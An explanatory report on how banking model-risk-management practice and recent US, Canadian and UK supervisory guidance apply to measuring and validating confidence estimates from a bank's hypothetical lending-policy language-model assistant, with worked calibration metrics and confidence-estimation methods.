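# Applying banking model risk management to uncertainty in deployed language models

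## Bank models, language models and confidence estimates

Banks use quantitative models to estimate things they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay or how much a portfolio may lose tomorrow. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. Model risk management is the set of practices a bank uses to list, test, limit, monitor and govern its models.

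Banks have also begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can give a confidence estimate with its answer, a number that readers take as the probability that the answer is correct. Supervisors have long expected banks to compare their older models' predictions with actual outcomes. It is not yet known whether this and related practices work for confidence estimates.

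### Two bank models

A default model estimates how likely each borrower is to stop repaying. *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), published by the Basel Committee, the international standard-setter for bank supervision, describes how banks usually build one. The bank scores each borrower using the information it has at the time, then sorts borrowers into grades so that better grades contain fewer future defaulters. It then assigns each grade a probability of default. Some statistical models produce that probability directly. With others, the bank uses past default rates. For example, if 20 of the 1,000 borrowers in a grade defaulted in a typical past year, the grade gets 2%. The probability helps determine the price of the loan and the capital that the bank must hold against it. Under the international capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements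 (BIS), the probability used for loans to companies and banks is the one-year figure for the borrower's grade, with a minimum of 0.03%.

A borrower either defaults or does not, so a bank cannot check a 2% default probability against one loan. It has to count defaults over many borrowers with the same grade.

The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines value at risk as the worst loss to expect on a portfolio over a given period, at a confidence level that the bank sets beforehand. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at 99% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. The Federal Reserve (2014) required banks subject to its market-risk rule to back-test this measure by comparing the trading loss on each of the latest 250 business days with that day's value at risk. If the model is right, losses should exceed the figure on two or three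 of those days.

A value-at-risk model calculates an amount of money for a probability the bank has chosen, whereas a default model estimates the probability of a fixed event. A confidence estimate has the same form as a default probability, but the event is "this answer is wrong" instead of "this borrower defaults".

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, then

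$$P(\text{answer}) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written.

Suppose someone asks a language model how much trading history a self-employed applicant must show. The model gives "two" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and, after "two", gives "years" 0.9, so "two years" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. But "24 months" means the same thing, and if the model gives that 0.18, the probability of an answer with this meaning is at least 0.72. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate this with the capital of France, which a model can give as "Paris" or as "It's Paris". The 0.72 is the probability that the model will write an answer with this meaning, which need not equal the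 probability that the answer is true.

Whether the two agree depends on training. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to improve its predictions of the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this process brings the two probabilities closer together. If a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from the answer would improve its predictions, and pre-training tends to make improvements that easy. In their experiments, the two probabilities did roughly match when base models answered in a word or a sentence. Where 70% of the sampled answers shared a meaning, that meaning was right about 70% of the time.

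Post-training, the second stage, trains a base model to answer questions and follow instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train the model further on selected examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer passes a check. This makes the model more useful, but its training no longer consists only of matching the frequencies in a body of text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning of this kind systematically broke the agreement between probability and accuracy, as did letting the model reason step by step before it answered.

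A bank rarely uses a language model by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system, which adds components such as a chat interface, filters and access to outside documents, and it notes that one company's chatbot may run on another company's model. A deployed language model typically consists of a vendor's model, standing instructions from the firm that uses it, passages that a search tool retrieves for each question, and users who decide what to ask. A change in any of these can change the answers, even if the model's weights stay the same.

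### The policy assistant

In a hypothetical example, a bank's loan officers ask a language model about lending policy. The bank rents the model from a vendor and has written instructions for it. For each question, a search tool fetches passages from the lending manual, and the model uses them to draft an answer with a stated confidence, such as 95%. A credit-policy specialist checks answers with a stated confidence below 70% before the officer sees them. The rest go straight to the officer. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the bank's policy. A wrong answer may lead an officer to reject an eligible applicant or approve a loan that the policy forbids.

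Tools similar to this policy assistant already exist. Citi, the US bank, has given staff a desktop tool called Citi Assist that searches the bank's policy and procedure documents.

The officer sees "95%" on the screen but has no access to the token probabilities behind the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that this is normally true in deployment, both for people and for other software that acts on the text. The model generates the stated figure token by token, like the rest of the answer. The bank could get a confidence estimate in other ways, but whichever it uses, its 70% threshold makes sense only if the estimates reflect how often the answers are correct.

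### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. If calibration is perfect, answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Discrimination is how well the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the stated percentages are inaccurate. Two extreme cases show that an estimate can be good in one way and poor in the other. In both, the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right.

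The first assistant assigns 80% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its answers are right, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A review threshold of 70% would send the specialist none of the answers, and a threshold of 85% would send all of them.

The second assistant assigns 99.9% confidence to each of its 800 right answers and 99% to each of its 200 wrong ones. It ranks its answers perfectly but is badly overconfident at 99%, where every answer is wrong. With the bank's threshold of 70%, all 200 errors reach the officers. A bank that knew the pattern could catch them all by raising the threshold to 99.5%. It could also apply recalibration, a correction that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy, which would turn 99% into zero. Recalibration cannot separate the first assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, because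 that assistant gives every answer the same confidence.

Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. The second assistant scores 1, and the first scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

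Real models can move towards the first case. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small open models for their confidence on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers for both right and wrong answers. The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward for accurate confidence. Its calibration improved, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly moved answers among a few common confidence values, which improved the match between confidence and accuracy on average.

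### Two measures and a worked example

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on miscalibration. The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ buckets by stated confidence. For each bucket $B_m$ the tester takes the gap between the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average stated confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bucket by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

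The Brier score needs no buckets. It is the average squared distance between each stated confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both measures. Suppose the policy assistant has given 1,000 answers, each with one of only three levels of confidence, and a specialist has marked them all.

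| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 528 | 88% | 7 points |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 60% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 4 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.070. On average, the stated confidence is off by seven percentage points, and here it is always too high.

For the Brier score, a right answer at 95% confidence contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and a wrong one contributes 0.95² = 0.9025. In the top bucket, 88% of answers are right, so the average is 0.88 × 0.0025 + 0.12 × 0.9025 = 0.1105. The same calculation gives 0.208 for the middle bucket and 0.248 for the lowest. Weighting the buckets by size gives an overall Brier score of 0.6 × 0.1105 + 0.3 × 0.208 + 0.1 × 0.248 = 0.1535.

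The practical effect is easier to see in the routing. The 100 answers at 60% go to the specialist, and the other 900 go straight to loan officers. If the stated confidences were accurate, the loan officers would receive 90 wrong answers, 30 among those at 95% and 60 among those at 80%. They actually receive 72 + 84 = 156.

| Assistant | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
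| Ranks perfectly, says 99% too often | 0.199 | 0.196 | 1 |
| Policy assistant | 0.070 | 0.154 | 0.665 |

The assistant with the best ECE of the three is the one whose confidence carries no information about any particular answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that anyone can push ECE towards zero by always stating the overall accuracy. ECE also depends on how the tester draws the buckets. The Brier score is harder to game, because its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. But it mixes the two qualities, and in this table it places the constant assistant ahead of the perfect ranker. It is also not very sensitive to the policy assistant's miscalibration. If the bank corrected the three levels to 88%, 72% and 56%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the Brier score would only fall from 0.1535 to 0.1485. A tester has to report at least two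 numbers to cover both qualities.

An ECE of 0.07 would be good for a model after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, using the probabilities each model gave to the four options. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19, and formatting the questions as a chat raised it to 0.22. These figures come from token probabilities on exam questions, so they give a sense of scale but do not predict what a bank would find in its own assistant.

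### The same check for both probabilities?

Credit-risk staff would recognise most of this. If grades replace the buckets and defaults replace the wrong answers, the table of 1,000 answers becomes an ordinary comparison of forecast and observed default rates. The Basel Committee studies make the distinction in almost the same terms: "Checking discriminatory power and checking calibration are different tasks." They also explain the AUROC with the same kind of random draw, using a defaulter and a non-defaulter instead of the two answers.

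In both fields, a Brier score is meaningful only when compared with the score from forecasting the average rate $p$ for every case, which is expected to be $p(1-p)$. For an assistant that errs 20% of the time, this is the 0.160 in the table. For a loan book with a default rate of 1%, it is 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the forecast does not distinguish between borrowers. The policy assistant's three levels of confidence improve on the Brier score of a constant 80% by about 4%.

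A default probability and a language model's stated confidence are both probabilities, so the same formulas apply to them. The formulas assume that someone has established which answers were right, and that the answers already marked resemble future ones. A loan book largely meets both assumptions, because missed payments reveal defaults and next year's borrowers will mostly want the same kinds of loan as this year's. The assumptions are harder to meet for the policy assistant. A specialist has to mark its answers to find out which were wrong, and later answers may differ from the marked ones because loan officers can ask anything they like and the vendor may replace the model before the marking is finished.

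## What supervisors ask, and whether a language model counts as a model

Bank supervisors have published guidance on how banks should check whether a model's outputs are right and whether the model still works on new cases. Whether any of it applies to the policy assistant depends on how each supervisor defines a model. The Canadian and UK definitions are broad enough to cover language models. The US banking agencies rewrote their guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI, which includes language models.

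### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. It was the standard US text for fifteen years. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Such a model has an input component for data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business information. In a model of loan default, these might be the borrower's accounts, the scoring formula, and the grade with its default probability. The inputs may be qualitative,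 such as a credit officer's opinion of a company's managers, but the output has to be quantitative. In a footnote, the agencies excluded more qualitative approaches from the guidance but said banks should still subject them to "a rigorous control process".

The agencies traced model risk to two main sources, error and misuse. A default model is in error if it forecasts a 2% default rate for borrowers who default at 4%. Misuse can do harm even if the model is accurate for its original purpose, for example if a bank applies a default model developed on salaried employees to the self-employed. The policy assistant can make an error by misstating the lending manual, and an officer can misuse it by asking it a tax question and trusting the answer.

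The main defence is validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected for its use, and finding its limitations. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave it three core elements:

- Evaluating conceptual soundness means judging a model's design, assumptions and data apart from its results. Reviewers read the developers' evidence, compare the approach with alternatives and check how far the output moves when an input changes slightly.
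- Ongoing monitoring means checking repeatedly that a model in use still performs as expected. The bank verifies that data feeds and code work as designed, compares the outputs with those of other models, and studies the cases in which staff overrode the model.
- Outcomes analysis means comparing a model's outputs with what happened. Back-testing is the form of it that uses a period the developers did not draw on when they built the model.

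The agencies expected a bank to validate a model before first use, as rigorously as its risk warranted, and to review every model at least once a year. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or tightly restrict its use, until it had fixed them.

Validation achieves little if the bank ignores the findings, so the agencies made "effective challenge" a guiding principle. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need enough independence from the developers to want to find faults, enough technical knowledge to find them, and enough authority in the bank to get them acted on.

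The bank also keeps a model inventory, a central list of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. An entry gives the model's purpose, the restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the date of its last update, past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. An entry for the policy assistant would have to include the vendor's model, the bank's instructions and the search tool.

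### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced this text on April 17, 2026, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much shorter but keeps its predecessor's title and most of its ideas, including the three elements of validation, effective challenge, and the warning that a sound model can be risky when misused.

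The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The output must still be a quantitative estimate.

Materiality, which the 2011 text treated briefly, now has a more exact role. It depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions rely on the model's output, which the bank can measure, for example, by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies regard models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as generally riskier than others. Overall model risk combines materiality with inherent risk, which comes from a model's complexity, assumptions and data. If a model is immaterial, the bank may just identify it and watch for changes that would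 make it material.

In the worked example, 156 of every 1,000 answers from the policy assistant reached loan officers with an error. As a rough illustration, if one in ten of those errors changes a decision on a $200,000 loan, every 1,000 questions lead to about 16 wrong decisions on $3.1 million of lending. A large bank might call that amount immaterial, but it would be harder to say the same of the roughly $310 million affected at 100,000 questions a year.

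The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management.

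The wording has softened to match. The word "should" appears throughout the 2011 text but only once in the 2026 text, in the footnote on generative AI. The 2026 text drops the annual review and lets the timing of validation depend on the model. The agencies describe the inventory as common industry practice. They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is finished, if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls.

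The footnote places generative and agentic AI outside the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, with limited human involvement. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it uses for any tool the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications.

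The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies did not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, though this is unconfirmed.

Despite the exclusion, by June examiners had begun asking banks in routine examinations about their use of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. That fits Stanley's (2026) argument in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks of these tools even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

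### The OCC examiner framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The bulletin that introduced it, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from an executive order. President Trump signed the order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the promise and growing capabilities of those technologies. The term therefore covers both the policy assistant and an ordinary fraud filter, whereas AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities.

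The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- Purpose concerns what the system may do. For the policy assistant, that might be answering questions about lending policy and nothing else.
- Risk concerns the consequences if an output or action is unfit for its purpose.
- Control covers the means of preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions, including human review, model risk management, data governance and cybersecurity.
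- Oversight establishes who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
- Resilience is the bank's ability to detect a failure, contain it and recover while critical business continues.
- Assurance is the evidence that the controls still work, from testing, documentation, checks on vendors and internal audit.

Under this framework, a bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The policy assistant lies between the two. It cannot approve a loan, but an officer may turn an applicant away because of what it writes.

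Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the framework certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. The bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the stakes, how fast the system changes, its non-determinism (the same question can produce different answers) and its reliance on models that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This matters for confidence estimates because ECE is an average, so a value of 0.07 could hide one type of question on which the assistant is confident and nearly always wrong.

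The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes, but they can read it to learn what an examiner may ask about. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly.

According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

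### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) chose a much broader definition. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, explicitly including AI and machine learning, that "processes input data to generate results". According to the Canadian law firm DWW, the version it replaces covered only models that generate quantitative estimates. The new wording removes that limit, which would have excluded most generated text.

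Firms that commented on the draft asked OSFI to narrow the definition. OSFI replied that the definition was "intentionally broad". Firms also asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI offered no blanket exemption and left each institution to decide how risky a given use is.

The risk rating can spare low-risk models from full scrutiny, as a narrower definition of a model might have done. An institution first identifies all its models and keeps a short record of each. It then separates those with negligible risk, which may not have to meet the full set of requirements. The rest go into the inventory, and their ratings determine how often and how deeply the institution reviews and monitors them. A tool that summarises meeting notes might count as negligible risk, but the policy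 assistant probably would not, because lending decisions depend on its answers.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in its *SS1/23* (2023). They took effect in May 2024 and apply to firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own internal models. Within those firms, they cover every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology. The PRA revised SS1/23 in April 2026, but the only paragraph marked as changed in its *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) concerns how long firms have to comply after they first receive permission to use internal models.

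The definition of a model therefore still applies. Like the US agencies, the PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical or similar theories to input data, but it allows the output to be "quantitative or qualitative". It also expects model risk to be higher when a model is hard to explain in plain terms, its output is hard to anticipate, or its results are hard to reproduce. A language model that draws its tokens at random tends to have all three features, so it rates as risky before the bank considers its purpose. The OCC examiner framework gives more weight to a model's purpose and consequences.

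| Document | Covers | Force | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance (withdrawn April 2026) | Banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC, and later the FDIC | Supervisory expectations | No mention; output must be quantitative |
| 2026 guidance | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | No criticism for non-compliance | Out of scope; the bank's own governance applies |
| OCC examiner framework | OCC examiners | No expectations of banks | Main subject |
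| E-23 (from May 1, 2027) | All federally regulated financial institutions in Canada | Supervisory expectations, scaled to risk | In scope |
| SS1/23 | UK firms with approved internal capital models | Supervisory expectations | No exclusion; text can count as output |

### The assistant's text and its confidence number

Suppose a loan officer asks how much trading history a self-employed applicant must show, and the assistant replies "two years" with 95% confidence.

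Under the 2011 guidance, the reply would probably not have counted as the output of a model, because the number in it is a rule from the manual, not an estimate. A bank could have argued the opposite using the guidance's three components of a model. A language model turns input data into quantitative estimates, the probabilities of the next token, and the finished text could be the reporting component that makes those estimates useful. But those probabilities concern which token comes next, while the officer wants to know what the policy requires. If the argument failed, the assistant would have come under the footnote on qualitative approaches, which called for a rigorous control process but did not describe one.

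The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover language models. Under the Canadian definition, the assistant's reply is plainly a result that comes from processing input data. The UK definition allows qualitative outputs, but the PRA also describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections. A bank could object that an answer about its own manual is none of these. However, the answer is an uncertain statement of what the manual requires, and an officer relies on it for a business decision. The PRA also says that its principles apply regardless of technology, which makes it more natural to read the definition as covering the assistant.

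The 95% is a quantitative estimate, so it meets the requirement that the text fails. The 2011 definition also required a method that applies statistical or other theories, and whether the figure meets that condition depends on how it was produced. If the bank puts the same question to the assistant 20 times and reports how often the answers agree, it is using an ordinary statistical method. If the model writes "95%" as the next few tokens of its reply, no formula for confidence produces the figure, which is more like a colleague's remark that she is 95% sure. The 2011 guidance accepted expert judgment as an input, but the bank still had to process that input by some method.

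Under the old definition, the same assistant might therefore have fallen outside the guidance when it displayed only text and inside it once the bank added a percentage. The 2026 guidance avoids this inconsistency because it excludes generative AI models as such, including the one that produced the percentage. E-23 and SS1/23 avoid it by covering both kinds of output.

The rule that sends answers below 70% to the specialist is a fixed comparison that uses no statistical theory, which is the kind of software the 2026 definition excludes. Its effect still depends entirely on the number it is given.

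### A recalibration layer

Now suppose the bank has learned that the assistant is overconfident and adds a recalibration layer. It takes the 1,000 answers that the specialist marked and fits a logistic regression, a formula that lenders have long used to estimate default probabilities:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(a + b \ln \frac{p}{1-p}\right)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the stated confidence, $q$ is the corrected confidence, and the bank estimates $a$ and $b$ from the marked answers. For the worked example the best fit is about $a = -0.02$ and $b = 0.68$, which turns 95%, 80% and 60% into 88%, 72% and 56%. The language model is unchanged, but officers now see the corrected confidence, and the 70% threshold applies to it.

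Neither the 2026 guidance nor the OCC's bulletin addresses this case. A bank could argue that the layer is in scope because it applies statistical theory to input data and produces a quantitative estimate. The agencies state that their principles apply to traditional statistical models, and the layer is neither generative nor agentic, since it cannot write a sentence or take an action. The agencies' reason for excluding generative and agentic AI also does not apply to the layer, because logistic regression is decades old and changes only when the bank refits it. If $p$ came from a credit analyst instead of a language model, few people would doubt that the formula was a model.

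The layer can also be material despite its size. The 72% for the middle group is estimated from 300 marked answers, so its standard error is about 2.6 percentage points and the true figure could easily be 69%. If it is, the bank should send the whole group, 300 of every 1,000 answers, to the specialist, but it currently sends none of them. A validator would be expected to notice that two fitted numbers determine where almost a third of the answers go.

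The first of two arguments for leaving the layer out is that the definition requires a "complex" method, and a bank could replace this formula with a three-row table that anyone can apply by hand. This argument is fairly weak, because the agencies exclude rule-based processes only if no statistical theory underpins their design or use, and a table fitted to marked answers is based on statistical theory. But the agencies do not say how complex a method has to be.

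The better argument is that the layer is part of a generative AI system, because it has no meaning by itself. It corrects the confidence of one language model, with one set of instructions, on the kinds of question officers were asking when the specialist marked the answers. If the vendor replaces the model, $a$ and $b$ describe a model the bank no longer uses. The footnote leaves the controls for generative AI systems to the bank's own governance. Treating the layer as in scope would also give banks a poor incentive, because a bank would have a model to validate if it corrected an overconfident 95%, but not if it showed officers the raw figure.

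The in-scope reading fits the words of the guidance better. In practice, it also brings much of what the footnote excludes back into scope. To validate the layer, the bank has to check that the layer's input data are relevant and that its estimates match outcomes. The only evidence on either point comes from comparing the language model's confidence with marked answers, which is outcomes analysis of the language model. The bank would not have to examine how the language model works inside, just as it can validate a formula that uses an analyst's ratings without explaining how the analyst thinks.

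The choice has little legal effect, because the guidance is unenforceable and the bank has to govern the assistant either way. But it may determine whether the layer gets an inventory entry, a scheduled review and a reviewer from outside the team that built it. In Canada the whole assistant will be in scope from May 2027, and the bank will only have to choose between one inventory entry and two. Under E-23, institutions should record each model's dependencies, so a separate entry for the layer would have to list the language model that feeds it.

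### Does generative AI need separate treatment?

Those who think the existing principles suffice point out that most of them concern how a bank uses a model and hardly cover its internal workings. A bank should know what a model is for, test it for that use, monitor whether it keeps working and give someone the power to stop it. These steps make sense for both a regression and a language model, even if the tests differ. OSFI takes this position. When firms asked what it expects of generative models compared with traditional ones, it replied that its outcomes and principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". It did add points on AI throughout the guideline, for example on explainability, models that adjust their own parameters, and drift (a change over time that alters a system's performance).

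Breeden and Woods (2026), the Bank of England deputy governors responsible for financial stability and for the PRA, defended a similar approach in a letter to UK ministers. They describe the PRA's principles as technology-agnostic and focused on outcomes, and say the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. They also report that most participants in recent discussions with banks and insurers did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. This is useful evidence that firms can work with the principles, but weaker evidence that the principles are adequate, because regulated firms have an interest in avoiding further rules and the same participants thought risk management would have to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI.

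Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that US examiners can rely on existing tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The OCC examiner framework gives his argument some support. The OCC wrote the framework for the systems that the 2026 guidance leaves out, but many of its components would be familiar to a model validator, including a defined purpose, testing, performance monitoring, documentation and independent challenge.

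A single policy for all models also covers the newest tools, even where guidance excludes them. Without one, a bank may have its most detailed procedures for models it has understood for decades and its fewest for the models it understands least. State attorneys general have objected to the federal approach and want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

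The US agencies gave only one reason for separate treatment, that the technology is novel and changing rapidly. They might also have argued that language models do not fit the usual assumptions of validation. A validator tests a particular model for a particular use and approves it for a period. If the vendor changes the model every few months and the same question can produce two different answers, it is unclear what the validator has approved. If guidance required banks to proceed as usual, they could then produce extensive documentation but learn little about the model. Such guidance might also commit supervisors to methods that soon become obsolete, which is an argument for gathering information first. The OCC examiner framework reflects some of these concerns, since it lets banks adapt their practices to non-determinism and continuous updates.

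This is a good argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against general principles, because the agencies did not identify any principle that fails for generative AI. Breeden and Woods also start from rapid change, but conclude that the general principles should stay in force, with regular reviews of whether AI needs anything more. Their approach also has a drawback. A UK bank knows that it should validate a language model, but SS1/23 does not specify what evidence would show that a stated confidence of 95% is justified.

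## How language models express confidence, and how accurate it is

To judge whether a stated confidence of 95% is justified, a bank has to know how the system produced the figure. The common methods estimate different probabilities, and each can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Two hypothetical answers from the policy assistant illustrate these differences.

The first is a repeated error. A loan officer asks how much trading history a limited company must show. The bank requires three years, but the assistant answers "two years" every time, perhaps because the search tool missed the right passage and two years is the usual rule at other lenders.

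The second is a reworded answer. The officer asks the same question about a self-employed applicant, for whom two years is correct. Over repeated runs, the assistant writes "two years", "24 months" or "two full years of accounts", all of which a specialist would accept. A good confidence estimate would be low for the repeated error and high for the reworded answer.

### Token probabilities and stated numbers

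The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability of the exact text, which is the product of its token probabilities. A wrong answer that the model repeats in the same words might score 0.97, while a correct answer that it words in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, scores at most 0.5. Length also lowers the score, so an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, scores only 0.36.

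Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoided the length problem by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. They ran into another problem, because a model that reasons before it answers has usually reached its answer during the reasoning, and the tokens of the final answer then get high probabilities whether that answer is right or wrong. On one set of questions, the average token probability was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but it ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods they compared. On mathematics problems, the AUROC was only 0.52.

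Vendors of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, but the bank can always ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". On that view, a stated 95% reflects the confidence a writer would typically attach to such an answer. The repeated error could easily get 95%, because people state the familiar two-year rule without hesitation. Rewording matters less here, since the number applies to whatever the model has just written.

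A model's stated confidence levels can also be inconsistent with each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100%. It did exceed 100% on datasets unlike the training data, even for a model they had trained to be well calibrated.

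### Agreement between answers

The bank can also ask the same question 20 times and measure how often the answers agree. If it groups the answers by meaning, the share in the largest group estimates the probability that the model gives an answer with that meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, summarises the spread across all the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

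$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

An entropy of zero means all the answers have the same meaning, and higher values mean more disagreement. Suppose the 20 runs for the self-employed applicant produce "two years" ten times, "24 months" six times and "two full years of accounts" four times. The entropy is 1.03 if each wording is its own group, but zero if all three are in one group, as it should be for an answer the model gives consistently.

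The repeated error also has an entropy of zero. Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistent because it knows the answer or because it makes the same mistake every time. More samples do not help, since the twenty-first answer will also be "two years".

The grouping can also be wrong. The bank would normally use another language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model might group "two years of accounts" with "two years of audited accounts", even though these are different requirements to a lender.

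### Probes and recalibration

Unlike the methods described so far, a probe uses information about which earlier answers were right. It is a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes internally as it processes text. The developer fits the probe to answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The probe's output estimates how often marked answers with similar activations were right.

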